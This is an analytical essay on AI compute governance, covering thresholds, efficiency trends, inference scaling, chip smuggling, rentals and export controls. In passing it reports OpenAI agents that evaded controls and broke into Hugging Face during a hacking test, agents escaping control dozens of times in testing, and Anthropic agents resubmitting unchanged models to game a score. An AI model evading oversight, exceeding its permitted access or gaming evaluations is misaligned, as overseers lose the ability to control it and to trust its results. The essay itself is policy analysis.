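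Lawyers could argue either way about whether the intrusion was a critical safety incident, which developers must report under California's SB 53. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), these incidents include a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR notes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The intrusion caused nothing on that scale, but the agents did evade controls, and the exception may not apply because the test measured hacking rather than honesty.

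California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older, more general law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could bring against a company that owned no chips. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

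A broader compute rule could have covered this case. A government might license large clusters on condition that the operator contains and monitors its internal tests. But somebody would have to specify what containment is sufficient. OpenAI had tested its own containment beforehand, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the quality of the technical work behind it.

### Technical work for governance

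Some engineering directly supports governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Heim and Anderljung, who helped define compute governance, are among the co-authors. The paper's definition of AI governance is close to Dafoe's but explicitly includes carrying out and enforcing decisions.

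Such work can show that a problem needs attention, help people choose between policies, or make it possible to carry out a policy. For example, a government may learn about the threat of faked recordings from a study of progress in generated video, and a good method for testing models from outside lets an auditor check a company's claims. Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems by the action needed, such as assessing, verifying or securing, and by whether it applies to data, compute, models or deployed systems. For compute, the problems include classifying what a cluster is being used for, verifying where chips are, and making hardware hard to tamper with. Many of the tools are speculative, and Reuel and colleagues don't claim that they can be built.

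They distinguish their field, technical AI governance, from AI safety by its aim, since it doesn't try to make AI systems safer directly. "Technical" describes the method, while "safety" and "governance" describe the purpose. An engineer who trains a model to be honest and one who builds a tamper-proof seal for a chip both do technical work, but only the first is doing technical AI safety. A diplomat who negotiates when inspectors may check the seal is doing non-technical governance work.

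A developer may evaluate a model's hacking ability to learn what to correct, and the same result can decide which duties apply. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or tests them with tools. That requirement depends on what a model can do, whereas SB 53's requirements depend on how much compute went into it. Brookings says the report that a developer publishes before a release under SB 53 must include the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. But the law sets no particular standard for those assessments, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

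A test that triggers duties has to meet a higher standard than one engineers use among themselves, because the developer may want a particular result. Anthropic's agents resubmitted unchanged models to try to get a better score, and a company could do the same. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, running the test 20 times and reporting the best result raises that chance to 64%. A regulator therefore has to limit the number of attempts or run the test itself, precautions that an engineer who only wants to compare two training methods doesn't need.

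Monitoring workloads is more clearly governance. A cloud provider already knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. The technical problem is to infer from this whether the customer is training a large model, without reading the customer's data or code. Solving it wouldn't change any model's behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, a perfect classifier would have correctly shown that OpenAI was running models, which was no cause for alarm. Reuel and colleagues also warn that tools for monitoring advanced chips could be used to spy on the chips' legitimate users.

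Verifying an agreement requires more, because the other party may lie. Suppose two countries agree to limit their training runs, and one of them presents the records of a run. In a method called proof of learning, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training and commits to them in advance, so that it can't alter them later. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and check that they arrive at nearly the same parameters. If the developer has falsified 10% of the stretches and the inspectors repeat 20, they have an 88% chance of repeating at least one false stretch. But honest records of one run don't rule out a secret run elsewhere, so the inspectors also need to know where the other chips are. And a run within the agreed limit may still produce a dangerous model.

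Some projects both improve a system's safety and support governance. Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly improves a system's safety unless it also supports governance, and their list includes models that resist malicious modification. Making an open-weight model hard to retrain for harmful uses makes that model safer. It also gives legislators who worry about open-weight models an alternative to banning their release.

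## Does dangerous AI need large amounts of compute?

Withholding chips doesn't make any model behave better, so the argument that compute governance leads to safer AI has to be indirect. It has three premises:

1. Dangerous AI needs large amounts of compute.
2. Somebody can control access to such amounts.
3. Those in control will use their power for safety.

If all three are true, control over compute makes advanced AI safer, because nobody can build a dangerous system without permission from people who are trying to prevent such systems. The next section covers whether compute can be controlled and whether that control serves safety.

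The premise that dangerous AI needs large amounts of compute has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that nobody will ever be able to build or run a dangerous system with little compute, so control over compute is a lasting safeguard. The weak reading is that new dangers appear first in systems that took a great deal of compute and later in systems that took less, so the safeguard is only temporary. Most of the objections below weaken the strong reading far more than the weak one.

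### The evidence from scaling

Language models get better at predicting text as developers train them with more compute, and the improvement follows regular patterns called scaling laws. Models that predict better tend to perform better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out this chain from compute to prediction, capability and finally risk, and concede that none of its three links is perfect. These imperfections compound. If the correlation at each link were 0.8 (an invented figure) and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between the two would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

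Developers have behaved as if scale matters. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) identifies GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, against about $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years earlier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶.

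These figures show that leading developers use enormous amounts of compute, but they don't prove that developers need that much. The cost is a reason to think they do, since a company that knew how to get the same model for a tenth of the money would presumably do so. Heim and Koessler put the compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, it would be closer to $126 million.

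### How quickly the requirement falls

Companies do learn to get the same model for a tenth of the money, though it takes them a while. As algorithms improve, the compute needed for a given capability falls by some factor each year, and the time until it has fallen tenfold is:

years = log 10 ÷ log (yearly factor)

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column gives the time until a single H100, running for a year at 40% of its peak, could train a model with that capability.

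| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 8.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.2 years |

Published estimates cover this whole range. Bengio and colleagues give 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. Part of the disagreement is over what to count. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies a 3-fold yearly gain from pre-training by another 3-fold for better post-training, an informal estimate from Anthropic, to get 9-fold in all.

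The measurements are also unreliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute at different dates, and finds yearly gains that vary by a factor of 16 on its scale of capability. It warns that a careless version of the method could take a fivefold difference between two models released a month apart and convert it to a yearly improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. The 60-fold estimate deserves similar caution, because if that rate lasted five years, one H100 could do the work of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under six minutes.

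Algorithmic progress may also have helped large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older architecture to the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the size of its training set. Both save a larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so some of the gains attributed to better algorithms over time may have come from the growing size of training runs. This evidence rests partly on extrapolation. If it is right, somebody with a few dozen chips has gained much less from recent progress than the usual figures imply, although a company that can afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has probably gained nearly as much as the leaders.

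Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Together with a 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the price of a given capability about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $70 million to train today would cost less than $1 million in three years.

*The Closing Window* concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold meant to catch dangerous models, and that developers could eventually train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics card were enough, governing compute would probably become infeasible. But lowering the threshold also brings more and more ordinary developers under it. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls 3-fold a year while the largest runs grow 5-fold, so the gap between a threshold lowered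 at that rate and the leading models widens 15-fold a year. Heim and Koessler therefore think it is unclear which way a threshold should move. Regulators might lower it as efficiency improves, or raise it if models just above it turn out to be harmless.

### Who gets there first

Pilz and colleagues have a reply to the objection from efficiency. In their model, the performance a developer can reach depends on its spending in two steps:

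performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Here fₕ converts dollars into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). The developers with the most compute keep advancing while others reach the levels of performance that those developers reached earlier.

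Suppose three developers can afford training runs of 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and a dangerous capability would take 10²⁷ FLOP today. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year and budgets stay constant, the largest developer reaches the capability in 2.1 years, the middle one in 4.2 and the smallest in 6.3. If the largest also increases its compute 5-fold a year, it reaches the capability in about 10 months, and its lead over the middle developer grows to more than three years.

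On this account, anyone who watches a few large developers will usually see a new danger before it is widespread. Governments can use that time to prepare, and the leading developers can use their better models for defence, such as finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The intrusion into Hugging Face fits this pattern, since the agents belonged to one of the largest developers.

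The interval may be shorter or less useful than the arithmetic implies. Pilz and colleagues warn that unless developers test thoroughly, a dangerous capability may be discovered only after the public has the model. A lead also doesn't help much where a weaker model is good enough to do harm. For example, even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. On the other hand, leading developers now publish far less about their methods than they did in 2019, which should slow everyone else down.

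The reply supports only the weak reading of the premise. On that reading, dangerous capabilities will eventually need little compute, so the reply's value depends on what people do before then.

### A method that didn't need AI chips

An efficiency gain could also change which chips developers need. Governments can control AI chips partly because these chips are such a small share of all chips. If ordinary processors worked as well for AI, controls on AI chips would do little to restrict developers.

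In 2019 this looked possible. Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019), in *SLIDE*, trained a neural network in one hour on a 44-core central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor found in any server. The same network took 3.5 hours on Nvidia's V100, then the best GPU available. The team, from Rice University and Intel, skipped most of the arithmetic. A network consists of layers of units, and only some of them respond strongly to any given input. A GPU normally calculates all of them anyway, because it is so fast at multiplying large tables of numbers. SLIDE sorted the units into "buckets" using locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar items together. For each input, it looked up the matching buckets and calculated only the units in them. If 1% of the units in each layer are active, training has to adjust only 0.01% of the connections between layers, because a connection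 matters only if the units at both ends are active.

Two years later, *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021) reported a further speedup of 2 to 7 times over the original program on the same processors. Anshumali Shrivastava, one of SLIDE's inventors, was involved in ThirdAI, a company that tried to apply the approach more widely. In August 2023, *How ThirdAI uses Ray for Parallel Training of Billion-Parameter Neural Networks* (Lakshman, Pranav and colleagues, 2023) described spreading such training over many CPUs. The next month, ThirdAI (2023) announced a language model with 2.5 billion parameters, which it called the first of its kind trained only on CPUs. Both 2023 sources are the company's accounts of its own product.

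Frontier developers still train on GPUs or TPUs rather than CPUs. The original result was for large, simple networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, trained on product-recommendation data. Language models are built differently, and the 2.5-billion-parameter model was small even for 2023. The hashing idea has lasted better than the goal of doing without GPUs. *MagicPIG* (2024) uses hashing to speed up text generation by language models, but the GPU computes the hashes and the CPU does the lookup.

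SLIDE is only one case, but it shows how headlines can mislead, because a large speedup on one kind of network is weak evidence of what it costs to train a frontier model. It also shows that the advantage of AI chips depends on the algorithms people use, so that advantage may not last.

### Buying performance at the time of use

Training compute measures only the computation used to build a model, but developers increasingly also improve performance by using more compute each time the model runs. OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Bengio and colleagues, yet GPT-5 does better on several benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions. A small developer might not have been able to do the same, since OpenAI had vast resources for both models.

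Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute. Studies suggest that ten times more inference on a task is often worth three to ten times more pre-training, so he counts each power of ten in inference as 0.7 of a power of ten in pre-training:

effective power of ten = power of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten in added inference

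If somebody trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then runs it with 10,000 times the normal inference compute, the exponent of its effective training compute is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model performs almost like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although its training used a tenth of the EU threshold.

Ord points out that the rule has limits. Many techniques reach a plateau where more inference stops helping, and a user who gave an older model 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. But developers have been raising these plateaus, and OpenAI showed that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are also largest where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. That probably includes some kinds of hacking, since an attacker can test whether a break-in works.

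Whether inference scaling undermines the premise depends on how often the user needs the extra performance. One H100, which almost any criminal group could rent, takes about an hour to supply ten thousand times the compute of an ordinary 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model. A service that used that much compute for each of a billion answers a day would need about 41 million H100s. Inference scaling therefore makes a few uses of a very capable system cheap, but makes mass use more dependent on compute than before.

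This helps settle an apparent disagreement about open-weight models. Ord expects them to become less dangerous if good performance requires a lot of inference, because users would have to pay for it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that inference narrows the gap between open and proprietary models and may lead malicious users to choose open ones. Ord's point applies to someone who wants to run a model at scale, while the paper's applies to someone with a single valuable target.

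Inference is also harder to monitor than training. Ord notes that it doesn't have to take place in one huge data centre, so a government that tracks only the largest sites would miss much of it.

Ord also considers a different future, in which developers use the extra inference during training. A model that reasons at length can produce better examples for its successor to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. The developers had the model play thousands of games with the help of a compute-intensive search through possible moves, trained it to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process. If language models improve like this, much of the compute will again be used in development, where it can count toward a threshold like the EU's.

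### Dangerous models that need little compute

Some models may be dangerous even though they took little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biological design tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. One H100 could train it in about three days. AlphaFold has been a great help to biologists, but a similar tool that predicted how viruses interact with human cells might help someone make a weapon. Even the special threshold that President Biden's executive order set for biological models, 10²³ operations, was a thousand times AlphaFold's training compute.

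Defenders of compute governance mostly accept this objection. Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, and Sastry and colleagues say that small-scale systems, such as specialised military ones, probably need other kinds of governance. A protein model is only one step towards a weapon, and governments can control the later steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But the premise is false on both readings for such models, because even the first dangerous ones don't need large amounts of compute.

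Misusing a large model can also take little compute once somebody else has trained it. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and at most about 14% for the large models they knew of. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is about 70,000 H100-hours, or a month on 100 chips, and removing a model's refusals can take much less. Under the new US rule, a Chinese company can rent far more than 100 chips without a licence, up to 758 at one site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also discusses distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one and may stay below every threshold.

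Creating a capable model takes a lot of compute, but altering one that is already public doesn't. Publishing a model can therefore shorten the interval that Pilz and colleagues describe. If efficiency improved 3-fold a year, it would take 2.1 years for the compute needed to train a given capability to fall tenfold. But if the developer publishes the model's parameters, everyone else can skip the training that same day, though they still need compute to run the model. A compute rule can apply to such a model only through its original developer, before the release, and the decision that matters is then whether to publish it.

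### The dispute over thresholds

Legal thresholds express the link between compute and danger as a number. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that nobody has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over any other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some known harms, such as leaking private training data, also increase with model size among models far below either threshold.

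Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B easily beats the much more dated Falcon 180B with fewer than a twentieth of the parameters. This is good evidence that size is a poor guide to ability but weaker evidence about compute, because an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as a 180-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22.5 times as much data.

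Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, but reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should be an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of the model itself should then determine what precautions it needs. Other laws use similar filters, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union without assuming that every such platform is harmful. A filter has to be easy to apply and available early, and a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, when there is no model to test.

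*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that thresholds based on compute or cost may be the only workable option until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well, and that a duty to register places very little burden on developers.

Hooker proposes two replacements. One is a threshold that changes each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models. This would stop the number of regulated models from growing rapidly, but it depends on how large a model is relative to others, not on how dangerous it is. A model worrying enough to regulate one year could be exempt the next simply because larger ones had appeared. Her other proposal, an index that combines several measures of performance, is closer to what regulators want to know. It would work better as the second stage of Heim and Koessler's scheme than as a replacement for the first stage, because nobody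 can measure performance before training.

Part of Heim and Koessler's advice is now outdated. They recommended counting only pre-training compute because post-training used so little. Developers have since moved more of their effort into reinforcement learning and inference, so a filter that ignores both will miss more of what makes a model capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training thresholds are still useful for initial screening but aren't sufficient regulation on their own, and that governments also need rules for inference. It adds that the people who propose such rules and the engineers who design ways to check inference have mostly ignored each other's work.

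The harsher the consequences of crossing a compute threshold, the more closely compute has to track danger. If developers only have to fill in a form and run some tests, a regulator can accept catching many harmless models. But a harmless developer who is refused chips may lose its whole project. Heim and Koessler say that cruder measures should trigger milder duties. Their defence of thresholds is therefore a good argument for using compute to see what developers are doing, but it gives much less support to the three-premise argument, which relies on denying people compute.

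## Can access to compute be controlled, and is it controlled for safety?

Refusing to supply someone with chips makes AI safer only if they can't get chips another way and the people refusing are trying to make AI safe. These two conditions are the second and third premises of the argument for control.

How tightly a government must control access to compute depends on its goal. About 8,000 H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak perform 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold. If a government mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival, it can tolerate a leak of 8,000 chips, because it cares about each side's share of the world's supply. But if it wants to stop anyone from completing a dangerous run of that size, the same leak is too large, even if everyone else has millions of chips.

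### Smuggling

Smugglers typically buy chips for delivery to a permitted country and then send them on to China. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on preventing chip trafficking, the indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about the buyers. In cases like this, investigators pieced together the route months or years later from shipping and payment records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that export controls depend on somebody being able to check where chips go after the sale, but don't provide a way to check.

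The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the total was equivalent to 660,000 H100s in computing power by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, it adjusted the known cases for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one probably handled. The results, about 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well, although both sets of evidence probably include some of the same chips. The weakest number is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but accepts that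 it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Two unproven cases also make up nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in its list of diversions. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, but the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000. Megaspeed has said there is "no evidence" of illicit exports, according to AP.

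The best-documented case is much smaller. A plea deal linked the company Hao Global to 1,776 H100 chips that are believed to have reached China. Running at 40% of their peak performance, these chips could complete a training run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five and a half months.

Other evidence supports a large total but doesn't settle its size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Trade statistics are more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

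If a government wants to keep its lead, smuggling mostly raises its rival's costs. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices may be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. Many orders are for a few hundred chips, so a developer who wants a large cluster has to deal with many sellers or one conspicuous one. Smuggling is a much bigger problem for a government that wants to prevent every run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because even at the low end of the estimate, a single developer would need to gather only 3% of the smuggled chips for such a run.

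### Rented chips

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which they could generally do legally. BIS advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity isn't an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The US government issued the November 2026 rule to close this gap.

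Nvidia had already tried its own limit. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reported that Nvidia told data centre operators earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Under that limit, an operator with 20,000 H100s could still rent 9,800 of them to Chinese customers, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under a year.

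Renting chips is easier to stop than smuggling them because the owner keeps the chips. An operator can cut off a customer in minutes, and a government can pressure an operator who will want more chips next year. A customer can still hide behind a company with no visible Chinese owner, but has to keep up the pretence throughout training.

The rule's weak point is legal, because Congress hasn't passed the bill that would have given BIS clear power over rentals. WilmerHale also notes the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, and reads it as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. But even if a court struck down the requirement for existing data centres, BIS could probably still refuse them new chips, so they would fall behind their competitors. The dispute therefore affects how quickly the rental gap closes more than whether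 it can be closed. Renting makes evasion harder and doesn't defeat control, provided that somebody checks the customers.

### Chips made in China

A country that makes its own chips doesn't need to smuggle or rent them. Its available compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, since developers can combine many slower chips.

China is far behind the United States in both the number and the power of the AI chips it produces. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents (the B300 is one of Nvidia's best chips) and Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as many. Hudson also reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which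 had been on sale for three months when Hudson wrote, was still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

In 2025 Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, predicted something similar in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He expected Huawei to have no chip as good as the H100 until late 2027, because its manufacturers were probably stuck with an older process that prints larger circuits. He argued that if Huawei's total output were a tenth of America's and the gap in quality grew six- or sevenfold, it would have to make 60 to 70 times as many chips to catch up. McGuire had helped to make the policy he was defending. Estimates of Huawei's output were also disputed. The US Commerce Department had said Huawei could make only 200,000 chips in 2025, while others expected millions, and Epoch AI cited a reported target of 400,000.

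These figures are much more encouraging for a government that wants to stay ahead than for one that wants to prevent a dangerous training run. A B300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so even the low estimate for Huawei in 2026 comes to about 155,000 H100-equivalents. In a single efficient cluster, that much hardware could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 days. In practice it would take longer, and a developer might not be able to gather the chips at all. Epoch AI noted that China's domestic supply was spread over many developers and had a high rate of defects.

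Making its own chips is the way for China to evade American control that is most likely to work permanently, because no American company or ally would be left in the supply chain to refuse to supply it. Export rules can't control those chips, though an agreement that included China still could.

### Training across many small sites

Another way to evade control is to divide one training run among many clusters, each too small for anyone to notice. However, sending data between clusters can be slow. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 140 gigabytes, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, whereas chips in an ordinary training run exchange results every few seconds. Researchers have therefore developed methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes.

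Large companies already train models across several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had used several of its data centres to train Gemini Ultra, then its largest model. Those data centres are huge buildings with excellent connections, and a government can easily find them. Training runs over the ordinary internet have been much smaller. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines in several countries to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb given earlier, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/170 of the EU threshold and 1/1,700 of California's. Others have since attempted larger runs. If runs of this kind grew tenfold a year, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP a little over three years after INTELLECT-1.

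Secrecy gets harder as the number of sites grows. A year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 500 sites with 16 H100s each, even if the slow connections cost nothing. Suppose each site had a 1% chance of being discovered during the year (an invented figure). The chance that at least one would be discovered is then:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

With 11 sites of about 730 chips each, it would be only 10%, so a few medium-sized sites are more worrying than hundreds of tiny ones.

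*The Closing Window* suggests several responses, including government limits on the memory of unmonitored clusters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model usually takes about 1.1 terabytes of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter, which would fill 14 H100s. A site with less memory can't easily hold its own copy of the model, so it has to exchange data with other sites much more often. Internet providers could also look for the regular traffic of a training run split across sites, though a skilled developer might disguise it. For now, developers can use small sites to evade controls, but doing so makes training more expensive. This kind of evasion would become a serious threat if the methods kept improving while the compute needed for a dangerous model fell.

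### Chips already in use

Governments could make all of these evasions harder with chips that prove their location or block unapproved work, but they can't add new circuits to chips already in data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends that governments track existing chips by other means and concentrate them in fewer places, perhaps by offering tax incentives to universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres.

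How long the old chips matter depends on how fast new ones outnumber them. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, and every new chip had the mechanism from a certain date, the share of the world's computing power without it would be:

share without the mechanism = 1 ÷ 2.5^(years since that date)

By this calculation, 40% of the world's AI computing power would still lack the mechanism after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. If the mechanism first took two years to design, test and put into production, it would be in about 94% of that computing power five years after the decision to build it. The wait would be shorter if older chips wore out, and could be prolonged indefinitely if a manufacturer left the mechanism out, as Huawei presumably would.

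Five years is a long time at the current pace of AI, and the remaining 6% would still be a lot of compute. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025, that total was about 22 million. Two more years of growth would bring it to nearly 140 million, all without the mechanism. Control over the largest future clusters would still be possible despite the delay, because they will mostly consist of new chips. But someone who needs only 8,000 older chips could find them for years, which is a reason to start early and use software in the meantime.

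### What the controls are for

Controls on compute have mainly had aims other than AI safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave national security and the worldwide adoption of American technology as its aims when it announced the November rule, and didn't mention AI safety. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for military and civilian frontier models, in an economic and military struggle between the United States and China.

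The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to controlling compute for safety. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarised its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who would accept certain safety and security measures. By that account, access depended on conduct as well as nationality. But the US government never enforced the rule and has abolished it.

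A rule made for national security can still make AI safer. If it reduces the number of developers who can train the most capable models, there are fewer to monitor. A larger lead over China could also give American developers time for safety work, since Dafoe's measure of competitive pressure falls when one competitor is far ahead. But it falls only for a developer that is ahead of everyone. Even if no Chinese company could train a frontier model, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be close competitors, and export controls wouldn't make either one spend another month testing a model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one of the companies that export controls are meant to keep ahead of China.

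The conditions BIS set in January for selling chips to China also reflect these aims. Requiring buyers to screen their customers helps safety by limiting who can use the chips. But the Federal Register text also requires that the exports not take factory capacity away from American customers. That condition protects American supply and applies equally to careful and reckless Chinese developers.

Export controls may even hinder a later agreement on safety. *The Closing Window* argues that sustained restraint will require countries to verify each other's compliance, because a country that slows down alone risks falling behind. The records and inspections needed to enforce export controls could help with verification. But smugglers avoid leaving such records, so the chips they deliver are the hardest for inspectors to find. And a government that has spent years evading American controls may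 be reluctant to let inspectors count its chips.

### Anderljung's warning

In the 2021 collection by Anderljung and Carlier, Anderljung worried that the United States and its allies would overuse their power over the chip supply and so push China to build its own chip industry. If that happened, the power would no longer be available when it was needed for safety.

He was largely right about overuse. The United States has changed its restrictions repeatedly since October 2022, and Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, observes that the country increasingly uses export controls as a tool of foreign policy and not primarily for national security. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, is an example. By April 2025, when the US government began to require an export licence for it, China had imported almost $18 billion worth. Smuggling became more attractive, and the Financial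 Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally over the next three months. The US government lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20 itself, which made it harder for the United States to gain leverage by threatening to withhold the chip.

The evidence on Chinese industry is more mixed. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI, so the controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from a stronger competitor. But China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022 and would have wanted independence anyway. The United States and its allies have also restricted the machines Chinese factories need, which may hurt the industry more than the extra demand helps it. Huawei's output is still 1% to 2% of America's, so Anderljung seems to have been right about the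 direction of the effect but not, so far, about the result.

### The chip makers' case

Nvidia has made much the same argument for selling chips to China. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. On this view, every chip Nvidia may not sell creates an opening for Huawei, which uses the revenue to improve its next product. Programmers write software for Chinese chips instead of American ones, and other countries may later adopt the software and the chips. The United States ends up with less money for research and less influence over how the world builds AI. If China is going to have powerful AI anyway, Nvidia would prefer that it run on American hardware.

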